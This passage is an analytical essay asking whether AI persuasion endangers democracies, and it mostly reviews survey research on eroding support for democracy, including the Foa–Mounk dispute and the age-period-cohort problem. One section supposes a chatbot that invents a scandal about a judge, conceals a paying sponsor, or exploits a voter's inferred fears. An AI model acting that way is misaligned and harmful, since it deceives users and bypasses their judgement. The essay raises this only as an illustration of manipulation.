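# Does AI persuasion threaten democracies where public support is eroding?

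## The question and the terms it uses

Public support for democracy is citizens' preference for democracy over other systems of government. Political scientists have studied it for more than sixty years, mostly because many of them believe that a democracy is unlikely to last if its citizens do not want it. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Democracy* (Claassen, Ackermann et al., 2024) lists Robert Dahl and Seymour Martin Lipset among those who held this view, and Adam Przeworski among those who think public opinion has little effect on whether a democracy survives. The disagreement became more pressing in the 2010s, when Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that support was eroding even in long-established democracies. Conversational AI has since added the worry that a system able to argue politics with millions of people individually, at little cost, might push opinion in a direction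 that harms democratic institutions.

That worry is really an argument with several steps, and it helps to write them out:

1. Support for democracy is low, or falling, in established democracies.
2. Low support makes it likelier that people in office will weaken elections, courts and other checks on their power.
3. AI can lower support for democracy, or can make voters readier to tolerate politicians who break democratic rules.
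4. AI can do this to enough people, and for long enough, to matter to institutions.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Support might be falling without politicians taking any notice. AI might change people's minds about taxes but not about democracy, or it might change their attitudes to democracy for only a day, among people whom a researcher had paid to read the argument. The failure of one step would not always remove the danger. If support turned out to be high and steady, the danger would be less urgent, but AI could still lower support later. Tolerance of rule-breaking could also threaten democracy without the first two steps, because a voter can sincerely prefer democracy to every alternative and still vote for her own party's candidate when he promises to ignore the courts.

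### Wanting democracy and liking the government

The distinction between attachment to a political system and approval of the people running it comes from the political scientist David Easton, who returned to it in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). He called approval of particular leaders and what they deliver "specific support", which rises and falls with them. "Diffuse support" is attachment to the system's institutions and principles. Easton thought it worked as a reservoir of goodwill that helps people put up with a government they dislike. After Watergate, Americans had lost confidence in one president, and he wondered whether they were coming to distrust all presidents, which would be far more serious for the system. The article opens with reports that the United States was suffering a "crisis of regime" and that Europe was in little better condition, so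 this worry is at least half a century old.

Support for democracy is a form of diffuse support, and researchers usually measure it by asking about it directly. In the World Values Survey, respondents rate a democratic political system as a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way of governing their country. Claassen and colleagues report that in most countries more than 90 percent give one of the two favourable answers. Critics suspect that many of these respondents are only paying lip service to democracy, so researchers also ask about alternatives, such as a strong leader who can do without parliament and elections.

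Satisfaction with democracy is a different measure, though commentators often confuse the two. The standard question asks how satisfied people are with "the way democracy works" in their own country, usually with four possible answers, from "very" to "not at all". Someone who cares a great deal about democracy may answer "not at all" because she thinks the government has captured the courts, while someone who voted for that government may be very satisfied for the same reason. Valgarðsson and Devine (2021) compared 2,086 surveys from 140 countries and found that survey projects mostly agreed on trends and on differences between countries, but often disagreed substantially about how many people in a given country were satisfied.

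Attitudes may not divide as Easton supposed. The political scientist Pippa Norris proposed a single continuum instead, running from approval of officeholders to national identity. Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested both ideas in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, using a panel of 34,094 Germans interviewed repeatedly between 2016 and 2024. Satisfaction with the chancellor and the government swung widely, while opposition to dictatorship hardly moved, much as Easton would have expected. But a single underlying scale fitted the answers best, and there was little sign of a reservoir, since people with a history of satisfaction were not much better protected when their satisfaction fell. However, the items on dictatorship, rule by experts and national identity fitted that scale rather poorly, possibly because respondents give the answer they think respectable, so a separate, deeper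 layer of support may still exist.

When a person's satisfaction with democracy dropped by one standard deviation (SD, a measure of how spread out answers are), their opposition to dictatorship was on average only about 0.02 SD lower at the next interview. This small link appeared under Olaf Scholz's chancellorship but not under Angela Merkel's. Falling satisfaction may be an early sign of falling support for democracy, but it is a weak one on these numbers, and it cannot replace a measure of support.

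### Consolidation and backsliding

Political scientists call a democracy "consolidated" when it is no longer in serious danger of breaking down. In the best-known definition, from *Toward Consolidated Democracies* (1996), Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan wrote that democracy has become "the only game in town". They meant this in three senses. In behaviour, no significant group is seriously trying to overthrow the regime or to secede by violence. In attitudes, the overwhelming majority believe, even in a severe crisis, that political change must come through democratic procedures. Constitutionally, everyone in politics is used to settling conflicts by established norms, and expects violations to harm whoever commits them and probably to fail.

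Only the condition about attitudes concerns mass opinion, so a survey that finds public support weakening has tested only one part of the definition. Linz and Stepan also required that elected rulers govern democratically. On their account, a freely elected president who violates the constitution and minority rights is not running a democracy, however large his majority.

Backsliding, as scholars now use the term, happens when officeholders weaken elections, courts, media freedom or other checks. Milan Svolik calls it "the subversion of democracy by democratically elected incumbents". Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and India are among the usual examples. The older picture of democratic breakdown was a coup or an insurgency, neither of which requires winning an election. An elected incumbent has to win one to take office and usually another while dismantling the checks, so the opinions of ordinary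 voters could plausibly make a difference.

Roberts, Bunce and colleagues, in *Global Challenges to Democracy*, doubt that consolidation ever made a democracy secure. Przeworski had calculated from the historical record that a democracy as rich as the United States would break down once in 1.8 million country-years. Then a sitting US president tried to overturn the 2020 election, most of his party in Congress supported or tolerated the attempt, and voters returned him to office in 2024. Przeworski himself had asked whether history is a reliable guide here. Roberts and colleagues prefer to treat democracy as a frontier that advances and recedes, which seems the safer assumption given the American case.

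### Measuring backsliding, and the quarrel over expert judgement

Two organisations supply most of the figures. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to score each country on many specific questions and combines the scores into indices. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers eight components:

- freedom of expression
- freedom of association
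- universal suffrage
- elected decision-makers
- free and fair elections
- judicial limits on the executive
- legislative limits on the executive
- equality before the law

Freedom House, an American organisation, has analysts rate political rights and civil liberties.

Both have reported decline for years. Democracy Without Borders, a campaigning organisation, reports from V-Dem's 2026 edition that 44 countries were "autocratizing", V-Dem's word for a sustained fall in the index, and only 18 were moving the other way. Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States were new to the list. V-Dem's steering committee reported that the United States had the largest fall between 2024 and 2025, 0.18 on the Liberal Democracy Index, while the great majority of countries stayed about where they were. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies, with US decline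 unprecedented* puts the American fall at 24 percent, with the country dropping from 20th to 51st place among 179.

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether there had been a global decline. They compared expert scores with indicators that anyone can check, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found that these changed little over the years in which the expert scores fell. The experts' standards may have drifted. Coders who read that democracy is in crisis may score the same conduct more harshly now than in 2005, which would lower the average even if nothing had changed. Alternatively, leaders may have learned subtler methods that simple counts miss. Little and Meng could not exclude this, but thought that existing evidence did not justify the claim of a major global decline. They also suggested that alarm in the American media might be influencing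 the scores, since many coders live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House that most of its analysts do not fit that description.

Levitsky and Way, in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, largely sided with Little and Meng, though they put much of the blame on presentation. V-Dem counted 44 democracies in 1986, 96 in 2017 and 90 in 2022. Yet its headline was that the world had returned to its 1986 level, because it weighted countries by population, so India's score moved the whole average. Levitsky and Way also complained that nobody can check the experts' reasons for their scores. For example, outsiders can only guess why V-Dem's coders marked Ukraine down after the 2014 uprising removed an autocratic president.

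These criticisms weaken confident claims about the world as a whole. They apply less to claims of a large democratic decline in one country when its causes are on the public record, and simple counts can miss that kind of decline. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* found that American elections were largely unaffected so far, and that the damage was to checks on the presidency, civil rights and the media, which came under pressure. A count of how often incumbents lose would miss almost all of this. Democratic Erosion (2025), a network of scholars, recommends also using records of individual events, which provide such detail but are hard to combine into a comparison between countries.

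Coder drift can also mislead tests of whether low support leads to backsliding. If a gloomy public mood lowers both the survey answers and the experts' scores, the two will fall together even where institutions have not changed.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a bill that would let the government dismiss judges. The chatbot might argue for the bill using accurate facts, so that she can see it is making an argument and look for flaws in it. This is persuasion by reasons, which democracies depend on. Or it might invent a scandal about a judge, conceal that the bill's sponsor is paying for the conversation, or exploit a fear of crime that it has inferred from her earlier messages. These are forms of manipulation, because they work by deceiving her or bypassing her judgement. A rough test is whether she would still be influenced if she knew exactly how the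 influence worked.

The boundary is not sharp. An advocate who uses only true facts but leaves out every inconvenient one is close to it. An appeal to emotion does not necessarily cross it, since anger at a real injustice is a response to a reason. The four-step argument above does not depend on the distinction, because someone convinced by an honest case for rule by experts supports democracy less, just as she would if a lie had convinced her. The distinction does matter to what the law should forbid, but an experiment that records only how far opinions moved cannot settle that question.

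### How researchers report an effect

Researchers report changes of opinion in several units, and the same result can look large or small depending on the unit. Suppose 1,000 people read an argument for letting the government overrule the courts, and another 1,000 read something unrelated. Everyone then rates the idea from 0 to 100. The group that read the argument averages 54 and the other group averages 50, so the effect is 4 points. If the answers in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 20, so that about two thirds of people fall within 20 points of their group's average, the effect is also 4/20, or 0.2 SD.

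If the ratings are converted to a yes or no, the size of the change depends on the cutoff. If everyone above 50 counts as in favour, the share rises from 50 to 58 percent, or 8 percentage points. If only people above 80 count, it rises from 6.7 to 9.7 percent. That is 3 percentage points, though a newspaper could truthfully call it a 45 percent increase. Dividing by the SD allows comparison between studies with different scales, but the result then depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. Among people with an SD of 10, the same 4 points would be 0.4 SD. An average also doesn't show who moved, since four points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that one person in ten shifted by 40.

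### What each kind of study can establish

Repeated surveys can show whether support for democracy is falling, and among whom, but they cannot show that a change in opinion affected institutions. To study that, researchers compare countries over many years and check whether low support came before democratic decline. There are few cases of decline in established democracies to study, and a third factor, such as an economic crisis, may have caused both the low support and the decline.

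Experiments are better at isolating causes. In a choice experiment, people pick between invented candidates whose features the researchers vary at random, which shows how many hypothetical votes a candidate loses by breaking democratic rules. In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives a message, so a difference in later answers is good evidence that the message caused it. However, the participants have agreed to pay attention, and researchers often question them only once, right afterwards. In field experiments, researchers give up some of that control to learn what happens when people can ignore the message.

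Researchers who study real elections and influence operations (organised and usually concealed attempts to sway opinion) can document what material circulated and how far it spread, but they can seldom tell how the vote would have gone without it. Modellers try to estimate how shifts in opinion change votes, and how those votes then affect institutions such as courts and newspapers. Their results depend heavily on what they assume about each step.

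## The claim that support is eroding, and the dispute over the survey data

The first step of the argument, that support is low or falling, became well known mainly through two short articles. In *The Democratic Disconnect*, Foa and Mounk (2016) argued that citizens in North America and Western Europe had become disenchanted with democracy itself, not only with the people running it. Political scientists already knew that turnout and trust in parliaments had fallen. Most were not alarmed, because they thought citizens had become more critical, and that critical citizens may value democracy even more because it lets them vote the government out. Foa and Mounk thought that people's answers to more direct questions made this view hard to defend.

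### The questions and the figures

Their evidence came mainly from waves 3 to 6 of the World Values Survey, which cover 1995 to 2014. The best-known figure comes from a question that the survey introduced in wave 5. Respondents rate how important it is for them "to live in a country that is governed democratically", from 1 ("not at all important") to 10 ("absolutely important"). Among Americans born before the Second World War, 72 percent chose 10, compared with about 30 percent of American millennials, whom Foa and Mounk defined as people born since 1980. The Dutch figures were 55 percent and about a third.

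Since 1995, the survey has asked respondents to rate democracy, army rule, rule by experts, and "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Between 1995 and the latest survey, in 2011, the share of Americans who thought army rule was good or very good rose from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6. Approval of a strong leader rose from 24 to 32 percent, and approval of rule by experts from 36 to 49 percent. Foa and Mounk reported that support for army rule had also risen in Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

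Some of their figures rest on very few people. They wrote that 35 percent of rich young Americans favoured army rule, up from 6 percent in 1995. But the 6 percent can only describe a small group, because their American sample contained 1,172 upper-income respondents across all four waves, and the young ones in 1995 had to be under about 26.

Foa and Mounk (2017), in *The Signs of Deconsolidation*, extended the claim to more countries and turned it into a test. Ronald Inglehart, a founder of the survey, had replied to the first article, and against him they showed that younger people were also less likely to pick 10 in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand. They called a democracy "deconsolidating" when three signs appear:

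- a sizable minority of citizens stops believing in democratic values
- these citizens become attracted to authoritarian alternatives, such as army rule
- they start voting for "antisystem" parties, candidates or movements, which reject basic elements of liberal democracy

Foa and Mounk offered the three signs as an early warning. Ratings such as Freedom House's describe how democratic a country is now, whereas the signs are supposed to indicate how long it will stay democratic. Foa and Mounk cited Venezuela and Poland as countries where the signs had appeared before democracy declined, but admitted that the idea still needed systematic testing. Surveys can measure only the first two signs. The third, votes for antisystem parties, comes from election results, and these parties can gain votes without anyone's view of democracy having changed.

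### Ten out of ten

In late 2016 the *New York Times* published a graph of the share of each generation that picked 10, and it went viral. The political scientist Erik Voeten objected in *That viral graph about millennials' declining support for democracy* (2016), on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, that the graph treats an answer of 9 the same as an answer of 1. Almost nobody answers 1, and when he plotted averages instead, the generations looked much closer together.

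An invented example shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose that in an older cohort 72 percent answer 10 and the other 28 percent answer 8. In a younger cohort 30 percent answer 10, 40 percent answer 9 and 30 percent answer 8. The averages are

older: 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 8 = 9.44

younger: 0.30 × 10 + 0.40 × 9 + 0.30 × 8 = 9.00

The gap of 42 percentage points between the cohorts shrinks to 0.44 points when we compare their average answers on the ten-point scale. If we count everyone who answered 9 or 10, the shares are nearly equal, at 72 and 70 percent. Neither cohort as a whole is close to indifferent to democracy.

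The actual American answers did not follow this pattern, however. Foa and Mounk had reported other cut-offs in an endnote that their critics rarely mention. The share answering 9 or 10 was 85 percent among Americans born in the 1930s and 43 percent among millennials. The share answering 5 or below, which is hard to read as enthusiasm, was 4 percent in the older group and 21 percent among millennials. Even if the ambiguous answers are assigned in the way that makes the generations look most alike, these percentages imply that the averages differ by roughly a full point, more than twice the gap in the invented example. The objection is much stronger in Europe, where the share answering 9 or 10 fell only from 68 to 59 percent between the same generations, and the share answering 5 or below rose from 6 to 11 percent.

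Foa and Mounk described a 10 as calling democracy "essential", but the question doesn't use that word. According to IHSN's *Importance of democracy (V140)*, an entry in an online survey catalogue, 42.7 percent of all respondents in wave 6 picked 10, and another 28.3 percent picked 8 or 9. An 8 or 9 is therefore a common answer and doesn't indicate disaffection.

Voeten added that the graph could not show a decline, because the survey had not asked this question in the 1990s. It had instead asked whether democracy, for all its problems, was better than any other form of government. In the mid-1990s, only about 40 percent of Americans born in the 1970s strongly agreed, though most of the rest agreed less strongly. Researchers could therefore have drawn an equally alarming graph twenty years earlier.

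### Which countries, and which question

Three longer critiques and a reply followed in 2017, in the Journal of Democracy's *Online Exchange on “Democratic Deconsolidation”*. Pippa Norris accused Foa and Mounk of cherry-picking their cases. She used waves 5 and 6 to check whether support fell from one birth cohort to the next in 24 countries that Freedom House rated as free and that had incomes per head above $16,000. On the question about having a democratic political system, support fell significantly in 12 of them, including all the English-speaking countries in her set, such as the United States, Britain and Australia, but not Germany, France, Italy or Spain. On the ten-point question, it fell in 18.

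The second count helps Foa and Mounk's case, as Norris acknowledged. Comparing the two counts also suggests that Foa and Mounk's choice of question mattered about as much as their choice of countries. Sweden and the Netherlands both appear in their 2017 chart of generational decline. In Norris's analysis, both countries show a decline on the ten-point question but not on the question about having a democratic system. Perhaps younger Swedes think democracy is a good system but feel less need to call it absolutely important because they have never lived near a dictatorship. Foa and Mounk had considered this explanation and rejected it because approval of authoritarian alternatives was rising too.

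The count of 12 countries out of 24 shows how widespread the pattern is, but very little about how worrying it is in any one country, because a statistically significant decline may be tiny. Norris had about 1,765 respondents per country on average. With that many people, a correlation of about 0.05 between birth cohort and support would pass the usual 5 percent significance test, while accounting for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers.

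### Trends over time

In his contribution to the exchange, Voeten looked for a decline directly instead of inferring one by comparing generations. He combined the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and defined his groups of countries in advance, so that he could not pick them for their results. One group was Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Another was every country with a top democracy rating throughout the period from 1995 to 2014, and a third added the remaining members of the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. He then subtracted each country's average from its scores, because different countries take part in different waves and the overall average would otherwise fall if a country with high support dropped out.

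Approval of each system stayed flat in the established democracies. Democracy remained by far the most popular, rule by experts came second, and army rule had almost no support. Approval changed only among the newer democracies in the widest group of countries, where support for a strong leader and for army rule rose by about 0.01 points a year on a four-point scale.

Voeten then repeated the analysis for people under 35. In most countries they were slightly less supportive of democracy than older people, but about as supportive as people of the same age had been in the mid-1990s. In a statistical model for The Monkey Cage, he tried to separate the effect of generation from that of age. The largest effect he found was that people born in the 1990s were about three percentage points more likely than people born in the 1960s to favour a strong leader. He found no generational drop in support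 for democracy itself.

This is good evidence against a general decline up to 2014. In *Searching for the Democratic Disconnect*, De Simone, Martini and colleagues (2026) also found stable abstract support in eight European democracies. But the average across some twenty countries can stay flat while support falls in one of them. Voeten found an exception in the United States, where people under 35 had become less favourable to democracy by 2011 and more favourable to all the alternatives. He warned that this might be a fluke, since it came from a single survey in which only 19 people under 35, or 3.5 percent, called army rule "very good". That implies a sample of about 540 Americans under 35. A figure of 24 percent from a group that size is uncertain by almost four points either way, and dividing the group by income or narrowing the age range would increase the uncertainty.

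### Have the supporters changed?

Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel accepted that support had declined but argued that the decline was trivial and misleading. They studied seven democracies: Germany, Spain, Sweden, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Argentina. Their index of support combined approval of a democratic system with rejection of army rule and of strong leaders. They found that it fell from 81 to 77 out of 100 between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The oldest cohort scored 79 and the youngest 74, and birth cohort accounted for 0.9 percent of the variation between individuals.

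Alexander and Welzel then divided the supporters of democracy by whether they tolerated divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Among people born before 1930, 36 percent were illiberal supporters of democracy and 25 percent were liberal ones. In the youngest cohort, the figures were 15 and 45 percent. Total support was almost the same (61 against 60 percent), but the majority of supporters had shifted from illiberal to liberal. They concluded that the younger supporters are more valuable, because they want a democracy with equal rights and civil liberties, while many older people who praise democracy have something less liberal in mind.

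A favourable answer about democracy does not mean the same thing in every generation, but it is less clear that tolerance in sexual matters is a good measure of commitment to liberal institutions. Somebody can approve of divorce and still want the president to ignore the courts. Alexander and Welzel found that liberal supporters of democracy were more likely to count free elections and civil rights as part of it, and to reject military takeover, but the correlation was 0.40, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

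Some American evidence also points the other way. Foa and Mounk found that 26 percent of millennials in the United States rated free elections 5 or lower out of 10 as a feature of democracy, compared with 10 percent of people born between the wars. A Pew survey that Norris cited found a much smaller difference on open and fair elections, and millennials were slightly more supportive of the right to protest than the oldest Americans. The evidence from 2017 doesn't clearly show whether young Americans were more or less supportive of liberal democracy than their grandparents.

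The critics also pointed out, about the third warning sign, that older people were more likely to vote for the candidates whom Foa and Mounk regarded as a threat. In exit polls that Voeten quoted, Donald Trump won 35 percent of voters under 30 in 2016 and 53 percent of those aged 45 and over. If lukewarm answers about democracy translated directly into antisystem votes, we would expect younger people to be more likely to vote for these candidates.

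### Why age, period and cohort cannot be separated

If young people in a survey care less about democracy than old people do, this may be an age effect, in which case they will grow out of it, or a cohort effect, in which case their generation will keep the attitude for life. We cannot tell which from a single survey, because everyone who was 25 in 2011 was also born around 1986. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) describes the apparent effect of age in such a survey as the true effect of age minus the true effect of birth year.

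Repeating the survey brings in a third possibility, a period effect, which is a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time, such as the mood after a financial crisis. It also brings in a mathematical obstacle, because a person's age always equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, explains the difficulty with a simple model, which for this subject would be

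support = constant + a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Adding any number v to the age effect a and the cohort effect c, and subtracting it from the period effect p, changes each person's predicted support by v × (age − year + birth year). This change is always zero, because age equals the survey year minus the birth year. Infinitely many combinations of the three effects therefore fit the data equally well, and more interviews will not help researchers choose between them.

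Foa and Mounk said explicitly that they had found a cohort effect, not an age effect, but three of their American figures show the problem with that claim. In 1995, 16 percent of Americans in their late teens or early twenties thought democracy was a bad way to run the country. By 2011, the share had risen to 20 percent in that same generation, and it was 24 percent among people who were then in their late teens or early twenties. Each row below lists changes, in percentage points, in the share calling democracy bad, and reproduces all three figures exactly.

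| Explanation | Growing 16 years older | Moving from 1995 to 2011 | Being born 16 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sours, but people mellow with age | −4 | +8 | 0 |
| Everyone sours, and each generation starts out more sour | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| People sour with age, and each generation starts out much more sour | +4 | 0 | +8 |

For example, the first row has no cohort effect. The generation that began at 16 percent gains 8 points from the changing times and loses 4 by growing older, which gives 20 percent. The newcomers of 2011 also gain the 8 points but have not yet aged, which gives 24 percent.

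If the general mood stopped worsening in 2011, the first of these explanations implies that 20 percent of millennials would think democracy a bad system sixteen years later, the second 24 percent and the third 28 percent. Young people were more negative about democracy in 2011 than in 1995, so the data rule out the simplest reassuring explanation, that the young are always this negative and nothing has changed. Even this conclusion depends on samples so small that a difference of a few points could be noise.

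The critics face the same difficulty. Norris showed that young Americans were already less enthusiastic than their elders in 1995 and 1999, and took this as a sign that the gap belongs to a stage of life. But if each year's newborns grew up slightly less attached to democracy than the previous year's, and nobody ever changed her mind, the gap between people of 20 and people of 70 would also be the same in every survey, while enthusiasm at any given age would fall over time. Norris's graph shows both a persistent gap and a fall over time, so it fits a steady generational decline about as well as it fits her own explanation. Alexander and Welzel also appealed to the life cycle, but their evidence concerned confidence in governments, parliaments and parties rather than support for democracy.

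Resolving this requires an assumption that the survey cannot confirm. Someone who assumes that ageing by itself has no effect on the answers can choose the middle row of the table, and can defend that assumption with what is known about how political attitudes form. Fosse and Winship add that the problem affects only straight-line trends. If support had been level for decades of births and then dropped suddenly among people born after 1980, the data could reveal the bend. Bell thinks that statistical techniques that seem to need no assumptions merely hide them. Matsumoto (2025), in *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization*, compared three such techniques on artificial data with known effects, and in one of the simulations none of them recovered those effects.

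### The reply

Foa and Mounk answered that their critics' findings supported their argument. Political scientists used to believe that consolidated democracies were safe, which implied that the overwhelming support consolidation requires should not erode in any of them. Norris had just found erosion in half, and those dozen counterexamples were enough to refute the universal claim.

The argument is valid, and it answers the objection that the decline is not uniform, but its counterexamples are weak. Foa and Mounk overreached in 2017 when they wrote of all longstanding democracies, though they didn't need so strong a claim to question the old confidence. In Norris's 12 countries, younger cohorts gave lower scores in surveys from 2005 to 2014. Describing this as something "happening" in those countries assumes that the differences between cohorts reflect a decline over time, which pooled surveys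 can't establish. A small difference between cohorts also doesn't mean that the overwhelming majority has gone, since nine people in ten still call democracy a good system. The sharp American decline that V-Dem recorded for 2025 is stronger evidence against the belief that consolidated democracies are safe, although it doesn't show that public attitudes were responsible.

The reply to the life-cycle objection is stronger. Foa and Mounk compared the first and last available surveys in each country and found that in most countries, including Britain, Germany and Poland, people aged 15 to 24 had become critical of democracy faster than people over 65. If young people were always more critical by the same amount, the gap between young and old would not change, so a widening gap needs another explanation. The cause could be temporary rather than generational. The comparison uses only two surveys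 per country, and in Britain, Finland, Norway and Switzerland the second took place in 2008 or 2009, when the financial crisis may have soured the young more than the old. Foa and Mounk conceded that they could not yet rule out such a temporary reaction.

They also cited a 2017 YouGov survey in which only a minority of people aged 16 to 26 in France, Italy and Poland called democracy the best form of government. Around 2000, large majorities of young Europeans had agreed that democracy "may have its problems" but was better than the alternatives. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledged, because the older statement allows for democracy's problems and is surely easier to accept.

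They answered the charge that the changes were too small to matter by proposing a threshold. They wrote that countries where more than 20 percent of people call democracy a bad system have been highly susceptible to authoritarian parties and leaders. Their examples included Russia, where 43 percent held that view in 1995, and Pakistan, where 32 percent did in 1997, two years before a military coup. But a list of countries where things went wrong cannot validate a threshold, because it omits any country that crossed the threshold and came to no harm. In Belarus, another of their examples, the survey took place two years after Alexander Lukashenko came to power, so its result could not have predicted his rise.

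The two sides were closest on the United States. Norris accepted that younger Americans approved less of democracy and that Americans of all ages had become more critical, and Voeten thought the American result deserved a closer look. In *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally*, Claassen and Magalhães later used 12 surveys from 1995 to 2019, rather than a handful, and attributed the age gap largely to a long decline in support from one generation to the next.

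## What later surveys show and what their questions measure

The surveys behind the 2017 dispute ended in 2014. Wuttke, Gavras and Schoen (2020) extended the European record to 2018 in *Have Europeans Grown Tired of Democracy?*, using the European Values Study in 18 established democracies. Because accusations of cherry-picking had run through the dispute, they published their choice of questions and their statistical methods before they obtained the data. They also posted all their results online, including those that did not fit into the article.

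### Eighteen European democracies

The article covers 1981 to 2018, but only its questions about trust in institutions go back to 1981. The results on democracy and strong leaders start in 1999, and most countries have just three surveys (1999, 2008 and 2018).

Wuttke and his co-authors tried to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Their model treats birth year as a smooth curve and sorts people into three age groups, 15 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 and over. The model can give an answer only because these groups are broad. It treats people of 31 and 59 as the same age, so age no longer exactly equals survey year minus birth year. Bell warned about this kind of hidden assumption. If people grew slightly more supportive of democracy with each year of age, the model could attribute some of that change to their generation. As a check, the three researchers repeated the analysis with a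 second method, which tends to understate differences between generations, and had less confidence in results that only one method produced.

In nearly every country, the average respondent favoured democracy more strongly in 2018 than in 2008, with age and generation held constant. Without those adjustments, average support rose notably in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom and fell slightly in Denmark. Generations differed little, and in Spain and the Netherlands the youngest generation favoured democracy more strongly than older ones. On the ten-point question about the importance of living in a democracy, ratings declined across generations only in Sweden and the United Kingdom, and only moderately.

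Approval of the alternatives was less uniform. On a scale from 0 (everyone calls it very bad) to 1 (everyone calls it very good), rule by a strong leader rose from 0.21 to 0.32 in Italy between 2008 and 2018. That is a large change, but 0.32 is still roughly the score if everyone answered "fairly bad". Approval fell in the Netherlands, Norway and Poland. In Norway and Sweden, people who came of age in the 1960s and 1970s were the most opposed to a strong leader, while older people and the youngest adults were more open to the idea. As the oldest die, young people with similar views replace them, so the national average should barely move. Army rule became more acceptable in France, Norway, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, particularly among the young.

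Wuttke and colleagues called people who endorse democracy but are open to undemocratic rule "democrats in name only", and thought their number was growing in some countries, particularly among the young. They inferred this from the averages on separate questions, which leave the size of the group uncertain. If 90 percent of a country favours democracy and 15 percent favours army rule, at least 5 percent must favour both, but the other 10 percent who favour army rule could be outright opponents of democracy. Wuttke and colleagues thought such modest changes were unlikely to threaten European democracy by themselves.

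### Why Foa and Mounk's later figures look worse

In the working paper *Democratic Deconsolidation in Developed Democracies, 1995-2018*, Foa and Mounk reached a gloomier conclusion by adding a 2017 Pew Research Center survey to the older data. Across the eight largest developed democracies, they found that approval of army rule had risen from 4.9 to 14.3 percent since the mid-1990s. The table compares their figures for several countries with what Wuttke's team found.

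| Country | Army rule "good", 1990s (%) | Army rule "good", 2017 (%) | European Values Study, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 17 | rise |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 15 | rise |
| Italy | 4.4 | 17 | no rise reported |
| Spain | 9 | 11 | no rise reported |
| Germany | 1.5 | 4 | no rise reported |
| Sweden | 3.8 | 4 | no rise reported |
| United States | 6.6 | 17 | not covered |
| Japan | 2.5 | 15 | not covered |

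Since two survey organisations found a rise in France and Britain, it is hard to dismiss there. The Italian jump is less certain.

The working paper's figures on democracy itself should be interpreted more cautiously. The share of people calling democracy a bad way to run their country rose from 8.8 percent in 1995-97 to 13.2 percent in 2010-14, and to 14.1 percent in 2017. Foa and Monk weighted these averages by population, so the United States counts for far more than Denmark. The 2017 figure also comes from a differently worded question. Pew asked about a system in which "representatives elected by citizens decide what becomes law", whereas earlier surveys had asked about a democratic system. Someone who is fed up with parliament and wants more referendums could reject the system Pew described and still approve of a democratic one.

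Some of the largest national increases span this change of wording. In Spain the share rose from about 5 percent in 1995 to 22 percent in 2017, and in Greece from 2 percent in 1999 to 20 percent. Yet when the European Values Study repeated the old question in Spain, the youngest generation was more enthusiastic. The new wording probably accounts for much of the Spanish increase. It cannot explain the increases in the United States (9.1 to 16.5 percent) and South Korea (15.4 to 22.6 percent), where the World Values Survey asked the same question throughout.

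### The American decline

Claassen and Magalhães examined American opinion using five World Values Surveys and seven surveys from the AmericasBarometer, a regional survey project. The share of Americans who rejected rule by a strong leader fell from 75 percent in 1995 to 62 percent in 2017. The share who agreed that democracy is better than any other form of government fell further, from 94 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2019.

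The second comparison is probably misleading. With age and birth year held constant, nearly all of the drop occurs between the first AmericasBarometer survey in 2006 and the second in 2008, with little further change up to 2019. Claassen and Magalhães suspected that the way the first survey was conducted had inflated its result.

The differences between generations are better evidence, because they appear within both sets of surveys. Americans born before or during the Second World War had a better than 80 percent chance of agreeing that democracy is best, compared with less than 70 percent for those born in the 1970s and 1980s. On a scale built from the five World Values Survey questions, people born since the 1980s scored more than half a standard deviation below those born around the time of the war. Each cohort born after the 1940s was less supportive than the one before it, which counts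 against the theory that millennials are a special case because they grew up after the Cold War. Once the model accounted for birth year, its four age groups did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that people become more attached to democracy as they age. Like the European study, though, this one has to use broad age groups to separate these effects, because a person's age and the survey year together determine their birth year.

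This would lower national support slowly, by roughly an eighth of a standard deviation per decade. That figure spreads half a standard deviation evenly over forty birth years, or 0.0125 standard deviations per year, and assumes that the average adult's year of birth moves forward by one each year. If ageing does not raise support, these estimates give no reason to expect the decline to reverse. Taken together, the other six rich democracies in the G7 showed no comparable decline.

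A more recent survey found the same age gap. *What's Driving Discontent?* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the survey, in which the Kettering Foundation and Gallup questioned 20,338 American adults in July and August 2025. The Fulcrum reports that 80 percent of those aged 65 and over agreed that democracy is the best form of government, compared with 53 percent of those aged 18 to 29. Some of the other 47 percent of the younger group may have no firm opinion rather than a preference for another form of government.

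Levine's *Americans' pride in democracy, by generation* is more reassuring. He finds in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, that today's age differences are fairly typical and that people change their views over their lives. However, his figures measure pride in democracy, which is probably closer to satisfaction than to support.

### What people mean by "democracy"

All these figures assume that people who praise democracy have roughly the same thing in mind. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, tested this with about 75,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in 60 countries. The respondents rated possible features of democracy from 1 (not essential) to 10 (essential). Of the nine features, three were liberal, such as free elections and civil rights, three concerned redistribution, such as taxing the rich to subsidise the poor, and three were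 authoritarian:

- religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws
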